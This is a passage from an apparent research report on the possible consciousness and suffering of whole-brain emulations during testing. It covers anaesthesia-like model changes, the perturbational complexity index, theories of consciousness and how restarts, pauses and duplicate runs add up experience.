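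Later research on pig brains has moved towards preserving activity. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) used an artificial circulation to keep the brain functioning. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) describes pumping a fluid based on whole blood through isolated brains, some of which were also connected to a liver. The researchers monitored the cortex's electrical activity as a sign of recovery, whereas Vrselja and colleagues would have treated it as a reason to intervene.

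### Ways to anaesthetise a model

Nobody has shown that any setting would make an emulation unconscious. The effects of drugs, sleep and surgery suggest five changes developers could try, separately or together.

| Change to the model | What it should suppress | Tests it still allows | Tests it ruins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen inhibition | spread of activity, and probably experience | comparison with recordings from an anaesthetised brain | waking firing rates, behaviour, recall |
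| Remove arousal signals | waking activity | sleep-like rhythms, connections within the cortex | attention, waking responses to stimuli |
| Weaken long-range connections | communication between regions | local circuits, one region at a time | correlations between regions, most cognitive tests |
| Block all firing | all spiking activity in the network | wiring checks, resting voltages, software faults | every test that depends on spikes |
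| Silence circuits for valence | suffering, but not experience | many tests of perception and movement | emotion, motivation, pain, probably decisions |

Strengthening inhibition would imitate propofol, a common anaesthetic. Propofol makes inhibitory currents stronger and longer-lasting, so neurons excite one another less easily. A modeller can get a similar effect by making each inhibitory signal fade more slowly. A great advantage of this method is that researchers can compare the model with recordings of a living brain under propofol. The dose is difficult to choose, however, because an anaesthetist can give more if a patient moves, but a model without a body can't move.

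Developers could remove arousal signals by silencing the relevant parts of the simulated brainstem or setting the neuromodulators to their levels in deep sleep. As with isolated cortex, this might do little if the developers had already built wakefulness into the model's other constants, and even if it produced something like sleep, the model might dream.

Weakening long-range connections is much easier in software than in an animal, because a developer can multiply the strength of every connection between regions by a small fraction. Natural sleep has a comparable effect. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* describes experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the cortex set off activity that spread through waking brains but stayed near the stimulated site in non-REM sleep. But one region might be able to have experiences without the others, in which case the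 developer might replace one large subject with several small ones.

Blocking all firing is the most dependable of these methods, and it still allows some testing. A developer can switch off the synapses and inject current into one neuron at a time, much as the Yale team tested neurons in slices. This should reveal cells with the wrong threshold and many ordinary programming errors, but it cannot show whether the neurons work properly together.

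The remaining approach is to assume that an emulation may have experiences and try to make them painless. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (Long and Resnik, 2025) proposes three precautions for brains revived after death: constant anaesthesia, opioids in short experiments to prevent boredom and loneliness, and a cingulotomy, which damages an area involved in the unpleasantness of pain. Long and Resnik regard the cingulotomy as the minimum. Developers could make the same change in an emulation and reverse it later. Sandberg's proposal of virtual painkillers is similar.

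Most of the evidence for cingulotomy concerns pain and depression, but the patients in the audit were distressed mainly by being paralysed. Nobody knows whether the operation would prevent that kind of panic. Opioids may be equally unreliable. Long and Resnik acknowledge that these drugs can cause nausea and distress, and a brain with no outputs could not report either. Silencing valence is therefore better as an extra precaution than as a substitute for unconsciousness.

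One of Long and Resnik's reasons for constant anaesthesia does not apply to ordinary emulations. They want to guard against the possibility that consciousness depends on quantum effects inside neurons, which anaesthetics might disrupt. A model that represents only voltages and synapses leaves these effects out, so it is not conscious if consciousness depends on them.

### The perturbational complexity index

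Developers would also need to check whether a change had worked. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), introduced in 2013, is promising because it does not require the subject to hear, understand or move. Researchers calculate it in five steps.

1. Perturb: a magnetic coil sends a brief pulse into the cortex.
2. Record: about 60 or more scalp electrodes record the response for 300 milliseconds. Software then estimates which parts of the cortex produced it.
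3. Binarise: a statistical test marks each place and moment with a 1 if activity differed significantly from its level before the pulse, and with a 0 if not.
4. Compress: the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a method also used to shrink computer files, counts the distinct patterns in the resulting grid.
5. Normalise: the researchers adjust this count for the size of the grid and its proportion of 1s.

If the grid has L entries, a proportion p of them are 1s, and the algorithm counts c patterns, then

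PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H), where H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H measures how unpredictable a grid with that proportion of 1s could be, and a large random grid has an index close to 1. If the pulse affects only one spot, most of the grid is empty and compresses well. If the whole cortex responds in unison, the rows are nearly identical and also compress well. The index is high only when activity spreads widely and differs from place to place.

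*Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* describes tests on people who were awake, asleep or under propofol, xenon or ketamine, and on patients with brain injuries. The index drops with propofol and xenon but stays high with ketamine, which suggests that it can detect disconnected consciousness. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, the index ranges from 0.19 to 0.31 in the vegetative state and from 0.32 to 0.49 in the minimally conscious state. The usual cut-off is 0.31.

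*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports an independent test of the index on 24 people with severe brain injuries. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 92 per cent. So did four of the 11 patients who showed no behavioural signs of consciousness. Those four might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong. The minimally conscious patient who scored below the cut-off is more worrying for a developer, because that case shows that a low score does not rule out experience.

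The measurement would be easier in a simulation, because a developer could inject current into chosen neurons and record every cell directly, without a coil or electrodes. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* mentions a version of the index for spikes recorded inside animals' brains, which would suit a spiking model. The developer would need to average many runs, as researchers do with living brains, even though each would be another run of a possibly conscious model. If the developer ran the model only twice from one checkpoint, with and without the pulse, and counted every difference as a response, the response could look far more complex than it is. This is because one extra spike in a chaotic network can eventually change the timing of spikes almost everywhere.

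As Cecconi and colleagues warned, a human threshold might not carry over. The cut-off depends on the electrodes, the statistical test and the brains used to calibrate it, and all of these change when researchers record single neurons. Many anaesthetists use a monitor that turns the EEG into a number called the bispectral index, and guidance treats values of 55 to 60 as suitable for surgery. Pandit cites a study in which awake volunteers' values dropped as low as 44 after they received a paralysing drug. The monitor may have been measuring muscle activity as well as brain activity. An emulation has no muscle activity, and it could differ from a patient in other ways that nobody has thought of.

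Developers could calibrate the index separately for each emulation. Before scanning a person's brain, they could measure its responses while the person was awake and while under propofol. After emulating it, they could calculate the EEG that the emulation would produce in each state. If the emulation's anaesthetised response matched the person's, this would be better evidence of unconsciousness than a score below 0.31. It would not settle whether silicon can support experience.

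### What only an awake run can show

Validation will eventually need awake runs, since only they can test abilities such as memory and planning. Anaesthesia may also hide the faults that would cause the most suffering. For example, an anaesthetised run could look normal even if developers had set the simulated carbon dioxide too high.

Engineers could find many faults in a brain emulation without running it awake. Missing connections, unstable calculations and inhibitory neurons mislabelled as excitatory can all distort an anaesthetised model's activity, and engineers can find some of these faults without simulating any firing. If a laboratory built 1,000 versions of a model and rejected 900 for such faults, it would have to run only 100 awake.

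Anaesthesia can also provide evidence about the awake model. If developers imitate propofol by changing only what the drug changes, the model should match recordings from the anaesthetised brain without further adjustment. A model that does this has passed a fairly demanding test. Removing the simulated drug effects and leaving the other parameters unchanged gives a specific prediction for wakefulness. The first awake run would then need to last only long enough to check that prediction.

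A short awake run could still be distressing. In the audit, distressing experiences lasted a median of three minutes and other experiences a median of one minute, but the difference was not statistically significant. Very brief episodes severely distressed some people. Staged testing can reduce the number of awake runs and the total time a model spends awake, but the conditions in each run also matter.

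Waking needs particular care. Two-thirds of the audit's cases arose while patients were going under or coming round. Those who came round too early were often still partly paralysed, commonly because staff had not made sure they could move again. Developers could avoid the equivalent mistake by connecting the simulated body and checking that it responds to the model's motor neurons before lifting the anaesthesia-like state.

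## Theories of consciousness applied to partial and input-starved runs

There is no test for consciousness in software, so developers have to rely on theories, and different theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same run. Three models illustrate the differences. The silent model is a whole-brain model in which no neuron fires, like the 2024 fly model. The cortical patch is a model of a piece of mammalian cortex, kept active by background drive. The bodiless brain, which nobody has built yet, is a model of a whole mammalian brain that is spontaneously active but has no senses, muscles or organs.

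Whether a test run could be conscious depends largely on whether computational functionalism is true. This is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the computer is made of. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts it with biological naturalism, which requires a living substrate, and with integrated information theory, which requires neither computation nor life.

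The table gives the verdict that seems to follow from each theory if the model includes every detail the theory treats as relevant. Most are inferences, because the theorists were not writing about development runs.

| Theory | Silent model | Cortical patch | Bodiless brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | no | very probably not | probably conscious |
| Higher-order | no | probably not | conscious if it represents its own states |
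| Recurrent processing | no | possibly | probably conscious |
| Integrated information, ordinary computer | no | no | no |
| Integrated information, brain-like hardware | possibly | possibly | probably conscious |
| Predictive processing, as a computation | no | doubtful | probably conscious |
| Embodied, with virtual bodies allowed | no | no | not until it has a body |
| Biological naturalism | no | no | no |

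### Workspace, higher-order and recurrent theories

According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when many processes can use it at once, such as reasoning, speech and the control of movement. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who applies several theories to brain emulation in *Everything and More*, points out that this is a claim about function. Sensory and frontal areas may compete for the workspace in human brains, but another system could perform the same function differently.

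The silent model has no current state for other processes to use, and the patch has few other processes that could use its state. The bodiless brain has no muscles, but it still has its systems for memory, reasoning and planning speech, so a memory could occupy its workspace as easily as something seen could.

Workspace theorists disagree over whether a state is conscious when it is merely available for broadcast or only when the brain actually broadcasts it. In the neural version, which is stricter, a conscious state "ignites" a network of frontal and parietal areas. Developers could check the spike record for ignition as well as firing rates, because a model could fire at natural rates without ever igniting.

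Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject has a second mental state about it, roughly a thought that one is in the first. Mandelbaum knows of no higher-order theorist who isn't a functionalist, so running in software would not rule out consciousness on these theories. A human emulation would probably have the required second states, while a mouse emulation might not, depending on how sophisticated they have to be. A patch of sensory cortex presumably has none. A frontal patch might have higher-order thoughts without the states they are about, and some higher-order theorists, including David Rosenthal, accept that such thoughts can produce an experience.

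Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed mainly for vision, requires less for experience. According to the theory, signals first pass up through the visual areas without producing experience, which begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. A patch of visual cortex with its internal loops intact could meet this condition alone, although random input might activate the loops without organising their activity into anything like a scene.

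The philosopher Ned Block argues that people can experience more than they can access. Subjects who briefly see three rows of four letters can report only three or four letters in total, but if the experimenter then picks a row, they can report three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters but could access only a few. If he is right, a patch's lack of a workspace does not show that it lacks experience. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation of the experiment.

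Researchers sympathetic to recurrent processing theory also disagree about whether it applies to software. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, include it among the theories they use to assess AI systems. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), groups it with theories about physical dynamics, which a computer might only imitate.

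### Integrated information

Integrated information theory measures how much a physical system's present state constrains its own past and future, beyond what its parts do separately. This quantity is called Φ (phi). According to the theory, a set of parts is conscious if its Φ is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it.

Silence counts for this purpose. Suppose neuron C fires whenever neuron A or neuron B fired a moment earlier, and treat the four possible earlier states of A and B as equally likely. If C is silent, neither A nor B can have fired, so three of the four possibilities drop out:

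information from silence = log₂(4/1) = 2 bits

information from firing = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.4 bits

C's silence therefore rules out more past states than its firing does. But if a drug holds C off, its silence rules out none, since C would have been silent anyway. Φ is much more elaborate, because it also covers the future and compares the whole system with versions of it cut into parts.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a nearly silent cortex might have experiences, perhaps like the contentless awareness some meditators describe. In their view, the same neurons would no longer contribute to experience if a drug or a laser disabled them, even though they would be just as silent as before.

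The theory applies to the hardware rather than to the simulated neurons, so this does not make the silent model a worry. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain with a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. They suspect that the computer's transistors would form many tiny systems with very low Φ and no large one, whatever program was running. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues studied small cases where a simple computer exactly simulates another system, and found that the two need not have the same experience.

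Whether a run is conscious may also depend on the hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an artificial silicon brain with a physical causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be as conscious as we are. On this view, a laboratory could create a conscious subject by moving its model from an ordinary computer to a chip with physical neurons and connections, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Leaving the chip's neurons at rest would not prevent this, so developers would have to disable them.

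The theory also supports the worry that weakening long-range connections on a brain-like chip could increase the number of conscious subjects. Tononi and Koch expect one mind to split abruptly into two as communication between the two hemispheres decreases.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan criticises what the theory implies about computers, because it would apply even to a flawless simulation of a human brain. Some sympathisers doubt that anyone can apply the theory yet. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The perturbational complexity index, used as a stand-in for Φ, does not approximate it. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the theory, which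 identifies consciousness with integrated information in every system, from a weak version, which is used only to look for correlates of consciousness in particular experiments. The index's success supports both versions, but only the strong one implies anything about computers.

Experiments on people are unlikely to settle whether software can be conscious. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025) describes a study in which supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on predictions in advance. More than 250 people took part, according to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*. Workspace theorists emphasised prefrontal areas, while integrated information theorists emphasised a region at the back of the cortex. ZME Science reports that the results weakened both theories but were not conclusive. Even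 a clear win for one theory would have left the question about software open, because every participant had a living brain.

### Predictive processing

Predictive processing accounts hold that the brain perceives by guessing what its sensory signals will be and revising those guesses when the signals differ. Seth calls conscious perception a "controlled hallucination", meaning that experience consists of the brain's best guesses, kept in check by the senses. A silent model makes no guesses, but a bodiless brain might keep making them without any sensory signals to correct them, which fits the images that blindfolded volunteers reported.

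Predictions about the body matter most for whether the experience is unpleasant. Seth links emotion and mood to predictions about heartbeat, blood chemistry and similar bodily states, which serve more to keep the body within safe limits than to discover facts about it. A brain copied from a living person might go on predicting a heartbeat. If it treated the missing signal as an error, no action could reduce that error. If it gave the signal no weight, it might feel nothing from that source. The theory does not predict which would happen, and the outcome could depend on the constants the developers choose.

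*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares two predictive theories. Active inference gives a central role to actions that make predictions come true, while neurorepresentationalism emphasises a rich multisensory picture of one's situation. A brain that can't move or sense seems to fit neither theory well, although a vivid dream would come close to what neurorepresentationalism describes. Corcoran, Haun and their collaborators plan experiments to test both theories against integrated information theory.

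The larger dispute is whether prediction is an algorithm that any computer could run. Seth thinks that in living brains it is a physical process, inseparable from metabolism. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) takes the more moderate view that a link between consciousness and embodied self-regulation counts against disembodied software being conscious but does not rule it out.

### Bodies and living matter

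Someone might hold that consciousness requires a body, that it requires life, or both. A virtual body could satisfy the first requirement but not the second.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that a mind may depend on its body and surroundings, and concludes that a simulation must then include them. Mandelbaum thinks this would be a small addition for anyone who had already copied a brain. If a mind does depend on them, an emulated brain without a body is unconscious and may become conscious when its developers attach one. The most deprived run would then be the safest, and a closed-loop run would need more care.

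Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that even an uploaded person would need a body. Maps of the senses and the body extend through much of the brain, including the hippocampus and frontal areas involved in higher thought, so nobody could separate a "pure" mind from the machinery for moving and sensing. That is a good reason to include those areas in an emulation. But a bodiless emulation would still contain them, so the argument suggests more strongly that it would be badly adapted to its situation than that it would be unconscious. Dreaming and paralysed people remain conscious, though their brains still receive some signals from their bodies.

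Biological naturalism is a more thorough objection. Seth argues that probably only living systems are conscious, though not all of them. Neurons constantly maintain themselves, and this affects their signalling. Some spikes, for example, seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a model that keeps the spikes but drops the chemistry separates processes that belong together. Simulating a process also does not generally produce it, just as a computer simulating rain does not get wet. On this view, all three models are unconscious, with or without input.

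Seth concedes that the case "is not watertight" and may be entirely wrong. He also allows that consciousness might need living matter but no body, and suggests organoids as a test case. So although his position rules out consciousness in a simulated network of neurons, it would not rule it out in a living network without a body.

Block's biological theory ties consciousness to the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery. Mandelbaum thinks the chemistry matters, though he does not claim the theory is true. Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts and silence an entire circuit, and drugs that treat depression act on brain chemistry without directly altering the wiring diagram. If he is right, a model built only from a wiring diagram may have no moods, and perhaps no experience. A functionalist can reply that developers should simulate the chemistry too.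 Developers probably will, to improve fidelity, and each addition would weaken this reason for thinking the model cannot suffer.

### Conditions for suffering

A conscious run could still be harmless. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, proposes four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

1. It has conscious experience.
2. It has a conscious self-model, so that it experiences the state as its own.
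3. The state has negative valence, which means that the system wants it to end.
4. The state is "transparent". The system cannot experience it as a mere representation, and so cannot distance itself from it.

Metzinger regards each condition as necessary but does not claim that the four together are sufficient. He still recommends moral consideration for anything that meets all four, because they might be sufficient.

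Suppose recurrent processing theory is right and a patch of visual cortex has flickers of experience. Without a self-model, the patch would not meet Metzinger's second condition for suffering, because nobody would own those experiences. This conclusion depends on his claim that suffering requires ownership, and it is less reassuring for a patch that includes areas representing the body. Seth also notes that one can argue for giving moral status to any conscious being, even if its experiences feel neither good nor bad.

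A bodiless brain might be in a blank state, experiencing darkness and silence and wishing for nothing else. Such a state fails the third condition, but it may be rare in humans. In small pilot studies, Metzinger's group messaged philosophy students at ten random times a day for a week and asked whether they would choose to relive the moment just before each message. They said yes for about 31 per cent of the moments. Metzinger stresses that the sample was neither representative nor large enough for statistical significance. He suspects that people often call a moment neutral when it contains mild frustration they have stopped trying to escape. Developers should therefore be wary of assuming that an adult brain with nothing to do would be content.

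A dream-like state usually meets the first, second and fourth conditions, since dreamers typically have a self and take the dream to be real, but whether they suffer depends on what they dream.

Panic could meet all four of Metzinger's conditions for suffering. He names loss of control and disintegration of the self as markers of suffering, and a brain emulation without a body might undergo both. It would send commands that had no effect, and its model of its own body would lose the signals that normally sustain it. The emulation would not need to understand any of this. Transparency does not require beliefs or language, so a mouse could meet that condition too.

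Understanding the situation might not help much either. An emulation could know that it was an emulation, remember agreeing to the procedure and still be unable to distance itself from the panic. Metzinger makes the general point that people can doubt something intellectually while still experiencing it as undeniable. Knowing that the state was about to end would help somewhat, as the anaesthetist's explanation helped the patient who was paralysed by mistake.

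The effect of isolation also depends heavily on whether the mind ever had a body. A copy of an adult has decades of bodily experience built into its synapses, including a detailed self-model, so it has a great deal to miss. Linssen and Lemmens also mention software that simulates the growth of a nervous system from one or a few cells. If that system never received bodily signals, it might never form a bodily self-model or learn to expect a body, and its isolation would be less likely to feel like a loss.

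But some needs do not depend on memory. Newborn animals try to breathe without having learned to. A mind without memories could therefore still feel short of air if developers set its simulated carbon dioxide level too high. Starting without memories would probably remove grief, confusion and the fear of having died, but not every kind of distress.

For Metzinger, the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment in which a negative state is part of a transparent self-model. If he is right, a run of a few seconds could contain several such moments. Shortening runs would reduce suffering but might not eliminate it.

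### Are broken runs harmless?

Early emulations will malfunction, and a malfunctioning brain model may be too disordered to be conscious. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Anders Sandberg recommends treating an emulation like the corresponding animal unless there is evidence against doing so. He gives two examples of such evidence. Electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the simulation "is not close at all". The equivalent of an epileptic seizure in the emulation might also mean that there was probably no consciousness, "but now we are getting closer to something that might be worrisome".

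It makes sense to distinguish random activity from realistic seizures, because almost any faulty program could produce random activity, while a realistic seizure requires a network that resembles a brain in its excitation, inhibition and wiring. Correcting a single parameter may be enough to produce normal activity in a model that has seizures.

Unbrainlike activity is still weaker evidence against consciousness than it looks. It removes the main reason for attributing consciousness to the model, which is its resemblance to an animal, but it doesn't prove that the model isn't conscious. In the same article, Sandberg speculates that software might experience something worse than suffering. Metzinger also thinks artificial suffering could take forms that humans can't imagine.

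How far a fault protects the subject depends on the kind of fault. Strong noise can drown out the influence of one neuron on another. In a small simulated network, Tononi and Koch found that adding noise reduced Φ and eventually broke the network into small systems. Enough noise would also prevent a workspace from holding a stable state. Moderate noise may not protect the subject, since a person with delirium can be conscious and terrified even though their brain is working badly.

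Several theories can explain why people lose consciousness during generalised seizures. Neurons across the cortex fire intensely but in much the same pattern, so their activity carries little information and, according to Tononi and Koch, Φ is low. Yet people can remain aware during a seizure confined to one part of the brain, and some feel intense fear. A seizure in an emulation could begin in one region and spread, and the emulation could be conscious before the seizure became general. A developer who checked only the final seconds of the run would miss that conscious phase.

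Wrongly scaled signals are the most dangerous fault. Suppose a programmer misplaces a decimal point and makes every signal from simulated pain fibres ten times too strong. The rest of the brain, including whatever makes it conscious, still works normally. The fault therefore changes what the emulation experiences but leaves it conscious, much as chronic pain does in a person. The same can happen with no body attached, if the error is in a constant that represents blood chemistry or in the strength of a fear circuit.

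"Broken" can also mean inaccurate. A model whose neurons fire 20 per cent too fast may fail as an emulation of a particular mouse and still work as a brain, because healthy mice also differ from one another. Failing a validation test shows that the model is not an accurate copy, but it could still be conscious and unhappy.

The argument that broken runs are harmless is strongest early in a project, when most faults produce silence, noise or runaway firing. Developers will correct those faults first because they are easy to see. The remaining faults will be harder to see and will allow organised activity, so broken runs will become more worrying as the project goes on.

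### What the verdicts depend on

None of these theories gives much reason to worry about a model that runs on an ordinary computer with all its neurons at rest. Because each theory supports this conclusion on different grounds, it is more secure than one that rests on a single theory. But it would not hold on brain-like hardware if integrated information theory were true.

The theories disagree about the cortical patch partly because they disagree about how much of a brain is needed for experience. Experiments on living brains could narrow that disagreement. On Metzinger's account, a patch with no self-model also couldn't suffer, which is a second, separate reason to think such a run is probably harmless.

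Whether a bodiless brain emulation is conscious depends almost entirely on whether software can be conscious. If computational functionalism is true, a faithful and active model probably would be conscious, unless consciousness also requires a body. If biological naturalism or strong integrated information theory is true, the model would be unconscious on an ordinary computer even with perfect senses and a perfect body. Apart from the embodied theories, none of these views requires current sensory input for consciousness, so developers can't assume that a model without input is unconscious. A laboratory that gives computational functionalism a 30 per cent chance of being true should put the chance that its bodiless brain is conscious below 30 per cent, but probably not far below if the model is faithful and awake.

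## Restarts, pauses and repeated runs

If a brain emulation is conscious whenever it runs, the amount of experience its developers create depends on how they start, stop and repeat their tests. Consider a parameter sweep with 500 settings. For each setting, the laboratory restarts the model 20 times, with different random background drive each time, and lets it run for 60 seconds of model time:

500 × 20 × 60 = 600,000 seconds ≈ 6.9 days

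No run lasts longer than a minute, but together they add up to about as much time as the Manitoba volunteers spent in isolation. Whether the sweep is as bad as a week of isolation depends on what carries over from one run to the next and on how quickly distress sets in. qntm's short story "Lena", the best-known fictional portrayal of repeated start-ups, is an imaginary encyclopedia entry about a man's brain scan that people repeatedly copy and start.

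### Pauses and the laboratory clock

When a programmer pauses an emulation, the computer keeps the values of its variables but stops updating them. No neuron fires and no voltage changes, so on most theories the model has no experiences, including the experience of waiting. The next update depends only on the stored state and the input, so given the same input, the emulation resumes in the same way whether the pause lasted a second or a year.

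An emulation might notice a jump in its surroundings when it resumes after a pause. If it sees through a camera, a person standing in front of it may seem to vanish. If the developers pause a simulated world along with the brain, there is no jump to notice. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare a person's survival as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and the comparison also suits a pause.

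If integrated information theory is true, developers would have to disable a brain-like chip rather than leave it idle. Disconnecting the body while the brain model keeps running does not pause the emulation, even if the engineer's screen shows no activity.

Stepwise debugging consists mostly of pauses. If a model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the software halts for one second after each step, one second of model time takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. An emulation in pain would experience one second of pain in that time. Stepwise debugging is therefore one of the less worrying practices, unless the programmer repeatedly reruns the same second.

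A fast computer has the opposite effect. At a thousand times real time, it finishes the whole sweep in ten minutes. A ten-minute limit on the laboratory clock would allow almost a week of experience on this computer, but only 0.06 seconds of model time in the stepwise debugger. Limits should therefore be set in model time, added up over every copy that runs.

Bostrom and Shulman support this way of counting. They hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. However, the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the duration that matters is objective or felt. If felt duration matters, model time is only an approximation, because a dull minute can seem longer than a busy one. Model time is still far better than clock time, which would count the debugger's one second of pain as three hours.

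### Three ways to run the same sweep

Typically, every run in the sweep starts from the same checkpoint. If the model is conscious, the sweep then consists of 10,000 one-minute episodes of experience, none of which includes a memory of another.

The developers could instead start each run from the state the last one ended in. The sweep would then be one episode lasting nearly a week. The subject would not notice the pauses, though it might notice when someone changed its settings.

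The runs could also be exact duplicates, with the same checkpoint, settings, inputs and random numbers. Developers repeat runs exactly to reproduce a fault or to check that a computer gives consistent results, although 10,000 repetitions would be excessive. A mixture of different and duplicate runs is more likely. If the laboratory used the same random numbers for all 20 restarts of each setting, it would produce 500 different minutes, each repeated 20 times.

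Let d(t) be the intensity of distress t seconds after a run begins. For N runs of length T, the totals are:

separate runs: N × ∫₀ᵀ d(t) dt

one continuous run: ∫₀ᴺᵀ d(t) dt

If distress is either present at a fixed intensity or absent, the sweep contains the following number of seconds of it:

| When distress occurs | Separate runs | One continuous run | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the time | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000, or 60 if duplicates count once |
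| Only after the first ten minutes | 0 | 599,400 | 0 |
| Only in the first ten seconds | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000, or 10 if duplicates count once |

Short runs protect the subject from distress that builds up slowly, but each new run repeats any distress that peaks at start-up. In this example, start-up panic adds up to nearly 28 hours. There is human evidence of both patterns. Isolation usually becomes hard to bear over hours or days, while sudden paralysis can cause panic within seconds.

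If both kinds of distress occurred, testing ten settings in each ten-minute run would be best on these figures. The sweep would then need only 1,000 start-ups, which would reduce the panic to 10,000 seconds, and each run would end before the slower kind of distress began. Nobody knows the real figures, so ten minutes may not be the right length in practice, but the example shows that the shortest possible runs do not always cause the least distress.

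The choice of checkpoint could matter even more than the length of the runs. Suppose distress takes ten minutes to develop, and developers save the checkpoint after the emulation has run without input for ten minutes. Every run would then begin in distress, and the total time in distress would be 600,000 seconds instead of zero. But if the problem is panic at start-up, developers could save the checkpoint after the panic has passed. The emulation would then panic once, and all 10,000 runs would begin from a calmer state.

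### Does forgetting cancel suffering?

Some of the harm of a bad experience comes from remembering it, so a reset can benefit the emulation. A reset emulation will not dread the next run because of the last one, and it cannot develop lasting trauma.

Resetting an emulation doesn't undo any suffering that has already happened. If forgetting cancelled suffering, whether a minute of panic mattered would depend on whether the engineer later erased the memory of it. It would also follow that a surgeon who operated without an anaesthetic did nothing wrong by causing the pain, as long as the patient was then given a drug to erase the memory. Some people might reasonably prefer a painful hour they will forget to a milder one they will remember, because of how the memory would affect their lives afterwards, but the forgotten hour would still be painful.

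Resetting an emulation also erases memories and adjustments that might help it. Ian Waterman and the people with locked-in syndrome had time to adjust, but an emulation that always returns to the same checkpoint has to start adjusting again in every run. If a developer explains at the end of one run that all is well, the emulation won't remember this in the next run unless the developer saves a new checkpoint that includes the explanation.

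### Do identical runs add experience?

The table gives two figures for exact duplicates because philosophers disagree about whether repeating an experience exactly creates more of it. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. According to the view he calls Duplication, they have two experiences that feel the same, while according to Unification, they have only one experience with two physical bases.

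Bostrom defends Duplication mainly because Unification has strange consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason not to make the copy. Torturing someone would also be less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else.

Such copies may well exist. Bostrom cites evidence that the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, regardless of what we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain, because every possible pain already exists.

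The view that each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it, would also make it hard to learn from observation. The cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 K, but in an infinite universe a few observers will see a faulty reading of 3.1 K. We can trust our own reading because accurate ones are much more common. On this view, accurate readings would be no more common than faulty ones.

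Past copies would also count. A person's brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 pm, when it entered a state that no brain had been in before, and stop two minutes later, when it entered a state that another brain had already been in. For the same reason, a laboratory that had run one painful minute of an emulation could repeat it 9,999 times without adding any pain.

The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom found was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same input. Surgeons swap small parts until all the matter in the two brains has changed places. If you are one of these brains, there is no moment at which you move, yet you end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that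 there can be two streams of experience throughout, whichever of them is yours.

Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to counting duplicates only once. He imagines a choice between emulating the happy life of one woman, Alice, many times and emulating the lives of many different people. The computers are isolated and deterministic, so every copy of Alice lives exactly the same life. Kent calls the view that the repeats add no value "replication futility", and the view that they add less value than new lives "replication inferiority". He finds it hard to see why it should matter whether the copies run one after another or all at once.

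One argument for futility is that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing it may not matter. Another is that instances are hard to count. Someone could imagine a line down the middle of every wire in a computer and claim there were two computers.

Bostrom's answer to the puzzle about wires is that an imaginary line changes nothing, but real insulation along the line creates two computers, because each half could then respond to a different input on its own. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) raises the question of whether a computer that does every computation twice for reliability contains two observers. On Bostrom's account, it contains one if it merges the results after each tiny operation, and two if it completes two long, independent computations and compares them at the end. A laboratory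 that ran the sweep on two separate machines to catch hardware errors would therefore double the total to 1.2 million seconds.

Kent's intuitions also seem less persuasive for suffering than for happiness. He thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting than one with a billion different people, and he would feel little gratitude for a promise to repeat a year of his life exactly. Variety may well make good lives more valuable, but it is much harder to believe that monotony makes pain less bad. The claim that all the copies share a single experience would apply to pain too, but Kent presents that claim only as a possible view.

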